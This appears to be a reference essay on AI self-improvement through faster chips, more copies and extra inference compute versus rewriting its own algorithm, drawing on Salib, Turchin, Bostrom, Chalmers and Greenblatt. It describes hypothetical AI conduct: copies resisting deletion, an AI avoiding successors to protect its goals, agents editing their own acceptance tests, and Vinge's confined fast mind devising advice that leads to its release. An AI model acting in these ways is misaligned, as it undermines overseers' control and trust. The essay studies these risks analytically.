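# Faster hardware and more copies as AI self-improvement: how safe they are and how far they go

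## Why an AI might distrust its own upgrades, and which upgrades leave its algorithm alone

In AI research, self-improvement is any process by which an AI system changes itself or builds a successor in order to perform better. Most discussion concerns an AI that rewrites its own algorithm, the procedure that turns its inputs into outputs. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose algorithm consists of the architecture (the layout of the network) and the weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training). An AI can also become more capable without changing its algorithm. These same-algorithm gains come from running on faster chips, running more copies, or using more computing for each problem.

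An AI that rewrites its algorithm may make itself worse without noticing, so a cautious AI might hold back. Running the same algorithm on more hardware appears to avoid this danger. The distinction matters for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### Reasons to improve and reasons to hesitate

A research AI whose only goal is to find better materials for batteries has a reason to improve itself, even though the goal doesn't mention self-improvement, because a faster or cleverer version would find more materials. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009) made the general argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, using the example of a chess-playing robot. A system that improves the efficiency of its algorithms, or the rate at which it learns, performs better from then on, whatever its goal. But a change that subtly alters the system's goals lasts just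 as long, and the system would then behave badly, by the standard of its present goals, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before modifying anything. That expectation fits an idealised agent that plans consistently over its whole future, but an AI built by present methods may be much more careless.

A rewrite can go wrong in two ways. Competence risk is the chance that a change meant to improve an AI makes it worse at its tasks, perhaps unnoticed. The battery AI might still look for good batteries after a rewrite but misread its laboratory data. Goal risk is the chance that a change leaves an AI, or its successor, pursuing different goals. The battery AI might then read the data perfectly but pursue high scores in its battery simulator instead of good batteries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar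 distinction, listing drift from the original objective separately from new skills that pass an agent's own flawed tests and then fail in use.

An AI that loses competence in an upgrade still has a motive to fix the problem, if it can see that something is wrong. An AI whose goal has shifted no longer has that motive. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) observes that it will not correct the error because it now has a new goal. The risk of a goal shift is also the basis for the argument that a capable AI might refuse to build an improved successor.

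### When the change damages the judge

Competence risk is serious because an AI may not be able to detect and undo a bad upgrade if the upgrade changed the faculty it uses for testing. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, says the harm depends on how deep the change goes, since a change to a low-level rule can impair a skill, while a change to the mechanism that revises rules can impair the capacity to detect or correct later changes. If the battery AI rewrites the part of itself that weighs experimental evidence, and the new version is overconfident, it will overrate its own results when it next reviews them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, raises the same worry about agents that edit their own acceptance tests, because a reported gain may then come from the new test rather than from better behaviour.

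There are now some figures on how often self-edits do harm. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a population of coding agents that modify their own code, with an archive that admits only agents that still compile and can still edit code. He (2026) analysed the system's public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, 49% of self-editing attempts produced a working agent. A typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. In a variant where every working agent replaced its parent, better or worse, the score started at 20% and never passed 23.3% in 80 rounds. The run that kept an archive and favoured high scorers as parents reached 50%. This suggests that most of the progress came from testing and selection, and that an agent unable to tell its good edits from its bad ones would have made almost no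 progress. The edits were proposed by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But the edits changed only the code around a fixed model, not the model's weights.

Current agents are much better at repairing failures than at noticing them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five kinds of task, improve them over repeated rounds, and in some formats add checks on the conditions the programs relied on. The researchers then froze the programs and changed the environment. The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% of the resulting failures in one arcade game and 89% in AppWorld, a suite of application interfaces. When the researchers called Codex back without hinting at what had changed, it repaired about 90% or more of the failures its checks had missed in the three domains where they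 measured this. The instructions were part of the problem. When Codex knew that only a failed check would call it back, the share of failures it missed on new programs fell from 69% to 6% in the arcade game and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld, though three open models still missed 84% or more.

Codex could make those repairs because it was separate from the broken program and its own judgement was intact. An AI that rewrites its own core has no intact system to repair it, unless it builds the new version separately and keeps the old one running to judge it. Turchin calls the old version the parent and the new one the child, and thinks this arrangement is hard to avoid but resource-intensive. The parent must be able to shut the child down before the child can resist, and must test it for bugs, ability and loyalty to the parent's goals.

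Even testing an upgrade's ability takes a long time. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, with a possible result of 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses. That estimate may be too low. If there are no draws, this result is only one standard deviation from an even score, so two equally good programs would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about one time in six. Reaching two standard deviations at the same win rate takes 40,000 games. Testing is harder in battery research, which lacks the clear winners of chess.

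An agent also needs a way to trust a smarter future self to pursue its goals, even though it can't predict exactly what that self will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this problem under the name Vingean reflection. Existing formal results cover only limited kinds of decision procedure.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that if updates may be arbitrary programs, no automated check that always finishes can both accept every update that improves the system and reject every update that doesn't. The proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. A check can still reject every update that doesn't help if it also rejects some that would. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite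 will help, so it misses infinitely many real improvements.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and few real updates will be designed to fool their examiner. A second result from the same paper doesn't depend on deception and is probably the more useful warning. Suppose a program can solve all 100 tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes one task fast but removes the ability to do another. After fifty updates, every one of which passed the test, the score has risen from 0 to 50, but the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 100 to 50.

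### Sorting the upgrades by what they change

Suppose the developers of the battery AI now put seven upgrades on offer. Sorted by what each one alters, they fall out as follows.

| Upgrade | What changes | Algorithm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chip | Time taken by each step | The same |
| More copies | Number of running instances | The same |
| More attempts or longer thinking | Computing spent on each problem | The same |
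| Compressed or approximated model | Precision or number of the weights | Close to the old one |
| Further training | Values of the weights | Altered |
| Larger model, same training recipe | Size of the network and all its weights | New |
| New architecture | Layout of the network and all its weights | New |

A faster chip raises serial speed, which is how fast one instance completes steps that each depend on the one before. If the battery AI needs a thousand such steps to work out why an electrolyte decays, a chip twice as fast halves the time. The 100-task benchmark shows why this looks much safer than a rewrite. On an ideal machine, correct answers stay correct, and some that were too slow now arrive within the time limit. The score therefore can't fall, and a higher score can't conceal tasks that the AI newly fails. Real machines suffer faults and do arithmetic in slightly different ways,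 which weakens this guarantee.

A copy is another running instance of the same model with the same weights. Adding copies lets an AI do more tasks at once but does not speed up a task whose steps must be done in order. Ten copies of the battery AI can examine ten families of compounds at once, but they cannot divide up the thousand steps about the electrolyte, because step 400 depends on step 399.

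The developers can also let the AI think for longer about each compound, or try the same problem fifty times and keep the best answer. This takes more inference compute, the computing used to run a trained model rather than train it. Koch notes that an ordinary language model generally does not modify its weights while it runs. The text it reads and writes changes only its temporary state. Repeated attempts do require one small addition, a rule for choosing among the fifty answers, and a poor rule can pick a bad answer even when the model has produced a good one.

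It is harder to say whether compression leaves the algorithm alone. The developers might round each weight to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper chips and answers sooner. They would see this as a gain in speed. But rounding changes the weights, and some outputs will differ as a result, so the AI has reason to ask for tests before it accepts.

Further training changes the weights by design, though people seldom think of it as rewriting an algorithm because they call it learning. For neural networks, learning belongs with the risky changes. A few days of training on battery papers could improve the AI's chemistry and worsen its statistics without anyone noticing. Turchin groups learning with extra hardware among the gradual changes that are safe for an AI, and reserves the label "intrinsically risky" for changes to its core, but partly concedes the problem by remarking that learning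 and changing the program are similar for neural networks.

Training a larger model by the same recipe produces a new algorithm, though it is the case most easily confused with a same-algorithm gain. Suppose the developers take the code, data and method that produced the battery AI and run them again with a network ten times the size and far more chips. They could accurately say that they had used more compute and kept the method, but that method is a procedure for producing an algorithm. Training usually starts the larger network from random numbers, and the final weights have no number-for-number relation to the old ones. In Koch's terms, the mechanism of modification and the criterion of success are unchanged, while the rules they act on are all new. If the developers spent the extra compute on inference instead, they would be running the old algorithm more.

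Both risks therefore return, and the old model's test results can no longer rule them out. The larger model will probably be better on average, as larger models from the same recipe usually are, but an average can hide serious failures. Turchin compares an AI that solves ten problems out of ten at one level of difficulty with another that solves nine out of ten at a higher level and fails miserably on the last. Their average performance may be equal, but only the first should drive a car. The battery AI cannot tell from the recipe which of the two its larger successor will resemble, or whether training has given that successor the same goal, so it has to test the successor from scratch. The same is true of a new architecture, where the AI has less past experience to go on.

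The remaining upgrades are the faster chip, the extra copies and the extra inference compute. Their safety depends on whether an unchanged algorithm stays as competent when it runs faster, in greater numbers or for longer. It may not, since the programs that Cao and colleagues froze later failed because their surroundings had changed, although their code had not. It also matters how far these upgrades can go before their gains become small. Turchin guessed at a factor of 2 to 5 from serial speed in the early stages and 100 to 1,000 or more from additional hardware, but these factors measure input rather than the resulting improvement. Turchin also expected the returns from running more copies to be roughly logarithmic. If so, going from one copy to two helps the battery AI as much as going from a thousand to two thousand.

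## The case that more speed and more copies are the safest upgrades

Much of the case for faster hardware and more copies as safe upgrades comes from a dispute over whether an AI would want to improve itself. The legal scholar Salib (2024) argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. An earlier version appeared in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, where several readers replied that the argument does not apply to faster processors and extra copies.

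### Why an AI might fear its successor

The usual argument that advanced AI endangers people rests on three claims. A highly capable system can have any goal, good or bad. Whatever its goal, it has reason to protect itself and gather resources. And alignment, making the system pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard. Salib points out that an AI building a more capable AI faces the same difficulties. If the battery AI trains a stronger successor that turns out to pursue high simulator scores, the two will compete for the same computers, and the successor will probably win. Salib writes that an AI would "fear" this, which is shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

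Salib argues that a successor could learn a different goal even if an AI trained it on an exact copy of its own training objective, which might seem to be an advantage over human developers. The cause would be goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world. Each chest used up a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When they moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, including the useless ones, before opening the last chest.

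In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips but fails by the standard of the first AI's actual goal. To pass that goal on, the first AI would have to locate it among billions of weights, which people cannot yet do reliably either.

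Salib argues that whether an AI would act on this depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. Salib expects them in that order, because each seems to require the one before it and something more. For example, to deliberately get better at reaching its goals, an AI must understand that it has goals and also have expertise in machine learning. A roughly human-level AI would therefore see the danger and stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. Salib predicted that progress would level off at that point, "at least if AIs have their way". Current models do a growing share of AI research at their developers' request, and progress has not levelled off. This is weak evidence about what an AI would choose for itself, because the developers made the choice. Salib also warned that people might push ahead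 anyway.

### Upgrades that need no training

Salib's argument works best against training, because training is where a new goal can form. Some replies to the forum version of the argument focused on upgrades that involve no training. One reader imagined being an upload, a human mind running as software. Such a mind could accept faster processors, more memory and better network connections with little worry, but would hesitate to change the algorithms behind its own thinking. It could also attach tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The reader suggested that deeper changes might then become safe, because the upload would have practised on small changes and would be clever enough to prove that some larger ones were sound. Another reader added that upgrades such as extra copies and better processors could take an AI well above human level without risking a catastrophe.

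Together, these replies give the battery AI a plan. It first moves to faster chips and starts more copies, then uses the added capacity to study its own workings and test possible rewrites. It adopts a rewrite only with good evidence that both its competence and its goal will survive. This undercuts Salib's argument for a plateau even if everything Salib says about successors is right. Salib thinks people have a real chance of solving alignment first because the AI would have to work on the problem at roughly human ability. An AI that could safely add speed and copies during the pause would soon be working on it with far more than human ability.

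Replying under the username petersalib, Salib agreed that some upgrades carry less risk, though he said it was hard to be certain which. He added that those upgrades also seemed less likely to transform what an AI can do, and were not the ones people usually worry about. That last point makes his thesis much narrower. If self-improvement means only changes that might disturb an AI's goals, it is no surprise that an AI would avoid it, and a takeoff could proceed by other means. The thesis therefore depends mostly on the claim that speed and copies add relatively little. Salib gives a reason to doubt this claim in a footnote to his own paper, where he warns that millions of freely coordinating human-level AIs might together simulate superintelligence.

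### Turchin's levels and the risk of halting

Turchin arrived at a similar preference by asking what an AI would have to change. Turchin describes a self-improving AI as a stack of levels, with hardware at the bottom, then learning, then code, and the final goal at the top, divided into about thirty sublevels. In this scheme, more or better hardware is the simplest improvement.

Turchin expects an AI to prefer gradual changes to revolutionary ones, and several of the article's arguments support this. An AI racing a rival has little time to improve itself, and small changes are quicker and more predictable. A large change in architecture may also force the AI to encode its goal in a new form, which could introduce errors.

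Rewriting the core, the code that runs constantly and does most of the thinking, can also stop the AI. If the battery AI makes a mistake while editing the code it is running on, it may crash and be unable to undo the edit. Building the new version separately avoids the crash, but the old version may then be unable to switch off the new one. Turchin treats this as a tradeoff between halting and rebellion. Swapping a chip is much safer. The swap can fail, for instance if the new chip is incompatible with the AI's software, but the weights are still in storage and an engineer can put the old chip back.

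Turchin also thought that gains at different levels might multiply, so an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence even if no improvement helped it make the next one. Ten independent doublings would give a factor of about 1,000. But Turchin's calculation relies heavily on learning, which changes a neural network's weights, and it assumes that a gain at one level leaves room for gains at the others, so it gives only limited support to the idea that hardware and copies alone could take an AI that far.

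### Copies as rivals

Salib's 2024 paper considers an AI that does no training and makes millions of exact copies of itself. Salib accepts that their goals would be identical, so goal misgeneralisation, the main argument against successors, does not apply. The remaining problem is that a goal can refer to whoever holds it. If an AI wants to maximise the amount of metal that it personally bends, it gains nothing when a copy bends some.

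Suppose the battery laboratory can test ten compounds a week. If the AI wants good materials to exist, a second copy does no harm, because the laboratory still runs ten tests and two instances can now choose them. But if the AI wants to find the materials itself, the copy is a competitor as able as it is, and sharing the laboratory equally cuts the AI's own tests from ten to five.

Salib expects self-referring goals to be the default, because training usually has to reward a system for what that system does. An AI that received a reward whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little. This is a good point about the reward, but it doesn't settle which goal the AI learns. Whenever the battery AI succeeded in training, it found a good material itself. The reward therefore fits the goal that someone finds good materials as well as it fits the goal that this AI finds them,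 and by Salib's account of misgeneralisation the AI might learn either. An AI that cared only about what its present instance achieves would also have little reason to work on upgrades whose benefits come after that instance has ended.

Even rival AIs might cooperate. Salib argues later in the same paper that AIs could coordinate better than people, partly because an AI can to some degree infer the plans of an exact copy. Turchin was more worried and warned that copies might start a war that nobody could stop. As remedies, Turchin proposed a control system that the AI does not copy and a theory of cooperation good enough for the AI to expect its copies to work with it.

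Salib also worries that a large group of copies, even without selfish goals, might act in ways that diverge from its members' goals, as companies and governments often do. The analogy is loose because employees differ from one another far more than new copies do. Experiments on groups of AI agents are a better guide.

### Copies with a short life

A reader of Salib's forum version proposed that an AI could control its copies by deleting each one after a short period or at the end of its task, and by preventing copies from making further copies. The reader thought this imperfect but safe enough for an AI that faced competitors or the threat of shutdown, at least while it looked for a more permanent solution to alignment.

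The proposal should work well against gradual drift. Copies with the same weights start out alike and diverge as they accumulate different notes and conversations, so a copy that lasts an hour has little time to diverge. The proposal does much less about self-referring goals, which set copies against one another from the start. A copy whose goal is to find materials itself has reason to resist deletion, and a deadline gives it reason to act quickly. A short life also doesn't prevent trouble among copies running at the same time, since a thousand of them can reach a bad joint decision within the hour. Something must also delete the copies reliably, so Turchin's control system is still needed.

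Short lives also slow the work. Suppose the electrolyte problem takes 1,000 steps in order and each copy lasts 100. If every copy after the first spends 20 steps reading its predecessor's notes, the work takes 13 copies and 1,240 steps, about a quarter more. The notes can also pass a mistake, or a drifting goal, from one copy to the next. Longer lives would reduce the reading but give each copy more time to drift.

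### Whether speed changes what an AI wants

Salib calls improving one's own hardware "relatively limited and low-risk", but notes that an AI doing this would need to take many complicated actions in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory, and that people would have a better chance of noticing. Turchin writes that specialised chips might make an AI 100 to 1,000 times as fast, but they would take at least a month to manufacture, and a large order could expose an AI acting in secret. Being noticed matters only if the AI has something to hide. Developers buy chips openly, and the battery AI could ask for more, though chip production may limit how many it gets.

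Salib's other reservation is that great speed might change a mind's priorities. Salib uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a software emulation of a human brain running at very high speed. The emulation would approach problems and weigh delays differently from the original person, and would find the slow physical world awkward to deal with. The battery AI would face the same pressures. At a thousand times its present speed, it could do about 19 years' worth of its present thinking while it waited for a one-week laboratory test, so it would probably run many more simulations and rely less on tests.

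That is a change of method, but the goal behind it could be the same. The emulation example is persuasive partly because a human brain keeps changing with experience, so centuries of thought would probably leave a different person. A model with fixed weights changes less, although its accumulated notes could still alter what it does. A footnote in Salib's forum version gives a more direct case, in which an AI that had developed goals about managing its own computing resources might find that running faster conflicted with them. This is possible, but it would take a rather unusual goal.

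### From safe gains to tested rewrites

In the plan's later stage, the AI uses its extra capacity to make rewrites safe. Whether this works depends on what kind of check a rewrite needs. Extra hardware is very useful for repeated trials. Turchin reports that a home computer needs about a day to play 10,000 games between two chess programs, so the longer test of 40,000 games would take about four days. A hundred computers could finish it in about an hour, because the games can run at the same time.

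More hardware helps much less against rare failures that depend on combinations of conditions. Turchin notes that the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A system with ten on-off settings has 1,024 combinations, and each further setting doubles the total. A thousandfold increase in hardware would therefore let the AI test every combination for only about ten more settings, so it could not expect to verify a rewrite of a large neural network by brute force. Testers normally use samples or reason about how a program works instead.

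Goals are even harder to check. A successor with a different goal might behave well in every test because passing served that goal, so the AI would want to read the goal directly from the weights. More copies would help with research on how to do this if it mainly needs labour, but much less if it needs an idea that none of the copies can produce. The forum reader's upload also added tools. Turchin likewise considers it probably safe for an AI to write small programs for particular tasks, provided that they do not become agents. Such tools leave the weights unchanged, but they go beyond adding speed and copies, and they account for part of the plan's appeal.

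Small risks also add up over a series of rewrites. If each accepted rewrite has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance of at least one flaw after fifty rewrites is about 40%. One forum reader suggested regular backups, but as Salib replied, an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore them. The original version could stay in charge of the backups and tests, as Turchin's parent AI does, and use extra speed and copies to help. Even then, it would find each later version harder to assess.

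### From goals to competence

Most of this debate is about goal risk. Salib asks whether a successor or a copy would want something else, and the readers mostly answer in the same terms. Their central reply also applies to competence risk, because neither a new chip nor a new copy involves any training. The worry about rivals does not apply to competence risk, because a copy that competes with the original for credit is still just as capable.

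Testing rewrites on extra hardware looks more promising for checking a successor's competence than its goals. A successor that has only become worse at statistics has no motive to hide it. A large enough set of statistical problems will probably reveal the loss, and the original can then reject the rewrite.

Using identical copies is more reassuring about goals than about competence. If the battery AI's goal is sound and does not refer to the AI itself, a million copies with that goal are just what it needs. But any weakness in statistics is copied too, so the copies are likely to overlook the same errors. Deleting them every hour does not help, since each replacement starts with the same weights.

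The change of method that comes with speed may also affect an AI's competence more than its goals. A battery AI that switches from laboratory tests to simulations when it gets faster may still aim to find good batteries. But if the simulator models electrolyte decay incorrectly, the AI will recommend worse materials than it did when it was slow, even though its weights haven't changed.

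## Could speed and numbers replace a better algorithm? The two main views

Salib could be right that a cautious AI would level off near human ability if speed and copies add little, but if they add a lot, such an AI could keep improving for a long time without changing its algorithm. People were arguing about this decades before today's models existed. Some expect a human-level AI to improve a great deal just by running faster and in more copies. Others expect those gains to stall until someone improves the algorithm.

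### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three ways a mind could far surpass ours, which Katja Grace summarises in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people do things that other animals can't. More hardware could give the battery AI speed and numbers, but higher quality would normally take a new algorithm.

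*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom estimates what a fast brain emulation could do. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures cover only thinking, so a thesis that needed a week of laboratory work would still take a week.

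A group can become more capable by adding members or by organising them better, and it does best on work that divides into parts. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom was stricter about groups. He said that companies and the scientific community were not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A thousand copies of the battery AI would be easier to talk to, since any one of them could reply, but a quick reply would come from only one copy.

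Bostrom expects each form of superintelligence to suit different tasks, but thinks that any of them could eventually create the others. A fast enough mind could spend its extra time designing a cleverer one, so speed and numbers can indirectly achieve as much as quality. However, the cleverer mind would have a new algorithm, which would bring back both competence risk and goal risk. A cautious AI that won't build such a successor is limited to what speed and numbers can do directly.

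### The speed explosion

One argument for speed concerns AIs that design computer chips. The philosopher David Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010) and credits it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that human chip designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that human-level AIs take over from them. The AIs finish the first doubling in two years. Running on the new chips, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, set out this series in 1996.

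The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. After n doublings, the AIs run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. The tenth doubling, which makes them 1,024 times as fast, comes about a day and a half before the four years are up. Taken literally, the series reaches infinite speed at the four-year mark. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he thinks the speed of human thought is unlikely to be close to the physical limit, so many doublings could come first.

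Each generation of AIs in this story can be the same program on a faster chip, so the story is an almost pure example of improvement without a better algorithm. In the version for which Chalmers states the four-year limit, each generation is also 10% more intelligent, but the limit comes entirely from the increase in speed. After ten generations, the AIs are about 2.6 times as intelligent and about 1,000 times as fast.

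The argument works only if every part of the cycle speeds up along with the designers. If a factory also takes three months to make each generation of chips, the tenth doubling comes after six and a half years instead of four, and no doubling can take less than three months. Progress would still be very fast by present standards, but it would not be an explosion. The argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of design work as the last, although chips may get harder to improve. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and, according to Chalmers, stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

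### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) make a more practical case in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They explore how much faster a company would improve its algorithms if AIs did all the research by comparing three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
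| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Usual mix after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and all three companies get the same total computing. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year for AIs that work 50 times as fast as people, partly because they work around the clock. The chips don't speed up, so 10 million of them do as much computing in that year as 200,000 would in 50 years.

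Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match SlowCorp's entire output. They reason that gaining time and staff should help about as much as losing them hurts, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why extra labour happens to stop mattering at the level today's companies have reached.

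Greenblatt and Lifland consider several possible explanations. Extra workers get in one another's way, and AutomatedCorp has an enormous number of them. The comparison allows for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while multiplying AutomatedCorp's by 50. Under their assumptions, each change alters the effective workforce by a factor of about three. A week may also be an especially awkward length of time for people, who can need days just to get started. The best researchers also matter more than typical ones, so SlowCorp may lose more from having no top researchers than AutomatedCorp gains from having only top researchers.

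A company may also already have a sensible balance of staff and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less, but one with a hundred times the usual water grows hardly any more. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computing it uses grew more than ten-millionfold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the extra computing remained useful.

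One reader replied that only experiments close in size to the largest current models matter. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has not grown ten-millionfold, and AutomatedCorp would soon run short of them. A tentative answer in the same discussion was that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, which would set it back a little over four years of progress but allow many more useful experiments.

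Another reader thought that SlowCorp would struggle mainly because today's methods suit today's ratio of chips to staff. SlowCorp could not finish a normal training run in its week, but a company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed better methods for them. This criticism of the SlowCorp half of the comparison seems right to me, and it means that SlowCorp's difficulties probably overstate the value of labour.

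In their last argument, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To those aliens, a company like NormalCorp would look like a huge step up, just as AutomatedCorp does to us. Without special knowledge of where we stand, they say, we should expect our next step to be about as valuable as the aliens'. But AutomatedCorp's staff could reason the same way about a company 50 times faster still, and so on without end. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that returns must shrink eventually, so the argument can't show that returns haven't already begun to shrink.

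Even if the best guess of 20 is right, it does not measure the effect of speed and numbers alone. Every AI at AutomatedCorp matches the world's best researchers, whereas NormalCorp employs mostly ordinary recruits. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AIs have overcome any lack of variety in their thinking, and an AI that can only copy itself can't assume that about its copies. The speedup is in discovering better algorithms, so an AI that refused to adopt them would get little of the benefit.

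### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes a purer case of speed and numbers. The interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour. Computing power for experiments would grow at its usual rate, and extra chips would run the copies.

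The researchers guessed that 900 times the labour would make AI progress roughly 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named computing power for experiments as the main limit. Only one guessed as high as 20 times, expecting 60 years of progress in three. At the low end, one expected three years of progress to take two years, and 30 years of progress to take ten.

The researchers disagreed about whether the advantage would shrink over time. One expected a tenfold speed-up over the first three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten years' worth, while two others expected the speed-up to increase. The five researchers came from the interviewers' professional networks and spoke in March 2024, when AI agents could do very little research. Their answers are weak evidence about the size of the gain, but they make AutomatedCorp's figure of 20 look high for a workforce that is only faster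 and larger.

### Faster minds and better minds

Responding to Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguished more sharply between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. If a computer running a society of simulated minds in a simulated world becomes twice as fast, their thoughts, clocks and conversations all speed up together. They notice nothing, and each problem takes them as many of their own days as before. A person outside sees them living at double speed, but if that person's mind also doubles in speed, they appear to live at their original pace.

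Chalmers counts Hutter among four contributors who wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely. The distinction concerns what speed is and leaves open how useful it can be. The battery AI would speed up while its competitors and the climate kept their old pace, so it would get its answers sooner in calendar time. But it would reach only the answers it could have reached at its old speed, given enough time.

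Some minds might never reach the important answers, however fast they run. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) called a fast human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity". He thought such a mind could still be dangerous. If it were confined but thought a million times as fast as the people confining it, a year of its thinking would take about 30 seconds of their time. It could have years to devise helpful-sounding advice that would lead to its release. But Vinge expected strong superhumanity to be profoundly different. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

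The example is persuasive about dogs, but it applies less easily to a human-level AI. People, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn and build on it the next year, and human knowledge has grown enormously since the invention of writing although human brains have changed very little. A thousand years of human-level thinking could therefore achieve a great deal. But that growth also involved billions of different people and constant contact with the physical world, which a single fast mind would lack. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time.

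### Can a crowd equal a genius?

A similar dispute concerns *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Tom Davidson and a colleague model a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. The model converts improvements in the AIs' ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. A reader objected that a much better researcher might make advances that no number of ordinary ones could make in the same time. For example, someone who could memorise and understand the whole internet might find easy discoveries that are almost invisible to everyone else.

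Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AIs, not from more or faster ones, but argued that converting ability into numbers of researchers could still give the right total. Suppose that raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation is worth as much as tripling their number, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson assumes that each further step in ability has the same effect, so six steps make progress about 11 times as fast, and the model counts them as 729 times as many researchers. He accepted that a real crowd of that size might never achieve as much as the smarter researchers it represents. He hoped that two unrealistic assumptions would roughly cancel out: that ability converts into numbers, and that adding researchers helps without limit.

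This is a reasonable defence of a model in which the AIs keep getting smarter. It doesn't apply to an AI that keeps the same algorithm, because its extra researchers would be copies, and Davidson himself says it is extremely unrealistic to assume constant returns to literal copies.

The exchange rate between quality and quantity is also very uncertain. Davidson's main estimates implied that a tenfold increase in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, makes research about 4 times as fast. A second calculation, using a survey of AI researchers and an estimate by Greenblatt, gave 2.2 times. With the lower figure, running twice as many copies would help more than doubling effective training compute, a result Davidson thought seemed wrong. Another reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that many of the model's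 inputs, including the returns to parallel labour, were little more than guesses.

A company can use better algorithms to run more copies of an AI, run them faster or make them more intelligent, according to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). Greenblatt estimated that a millionfold algorithmic gain might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. Much of the growth in numbers that people expect during a takeoff would therefore come from new algorithms. An AI that declined to use them would need a thousand times as much hardware to run the same number of copies.

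However, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that extremely powerful AI could arrive even without superhuman judgement about which research to pursue. Most of its simulations produced a 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold increase in AI efficiency by 2035. But the model includes continuing algorithmic progress, so it supports the idea that many ordinary researchers could find better algorithms, not that an AI could do without better algorithms.

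### Ten times the speed or ten times the people

Much of the disagreement comes from thinking about different tasks. Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed, depending on how much their search times varied and whether they found a clever way to share the work.

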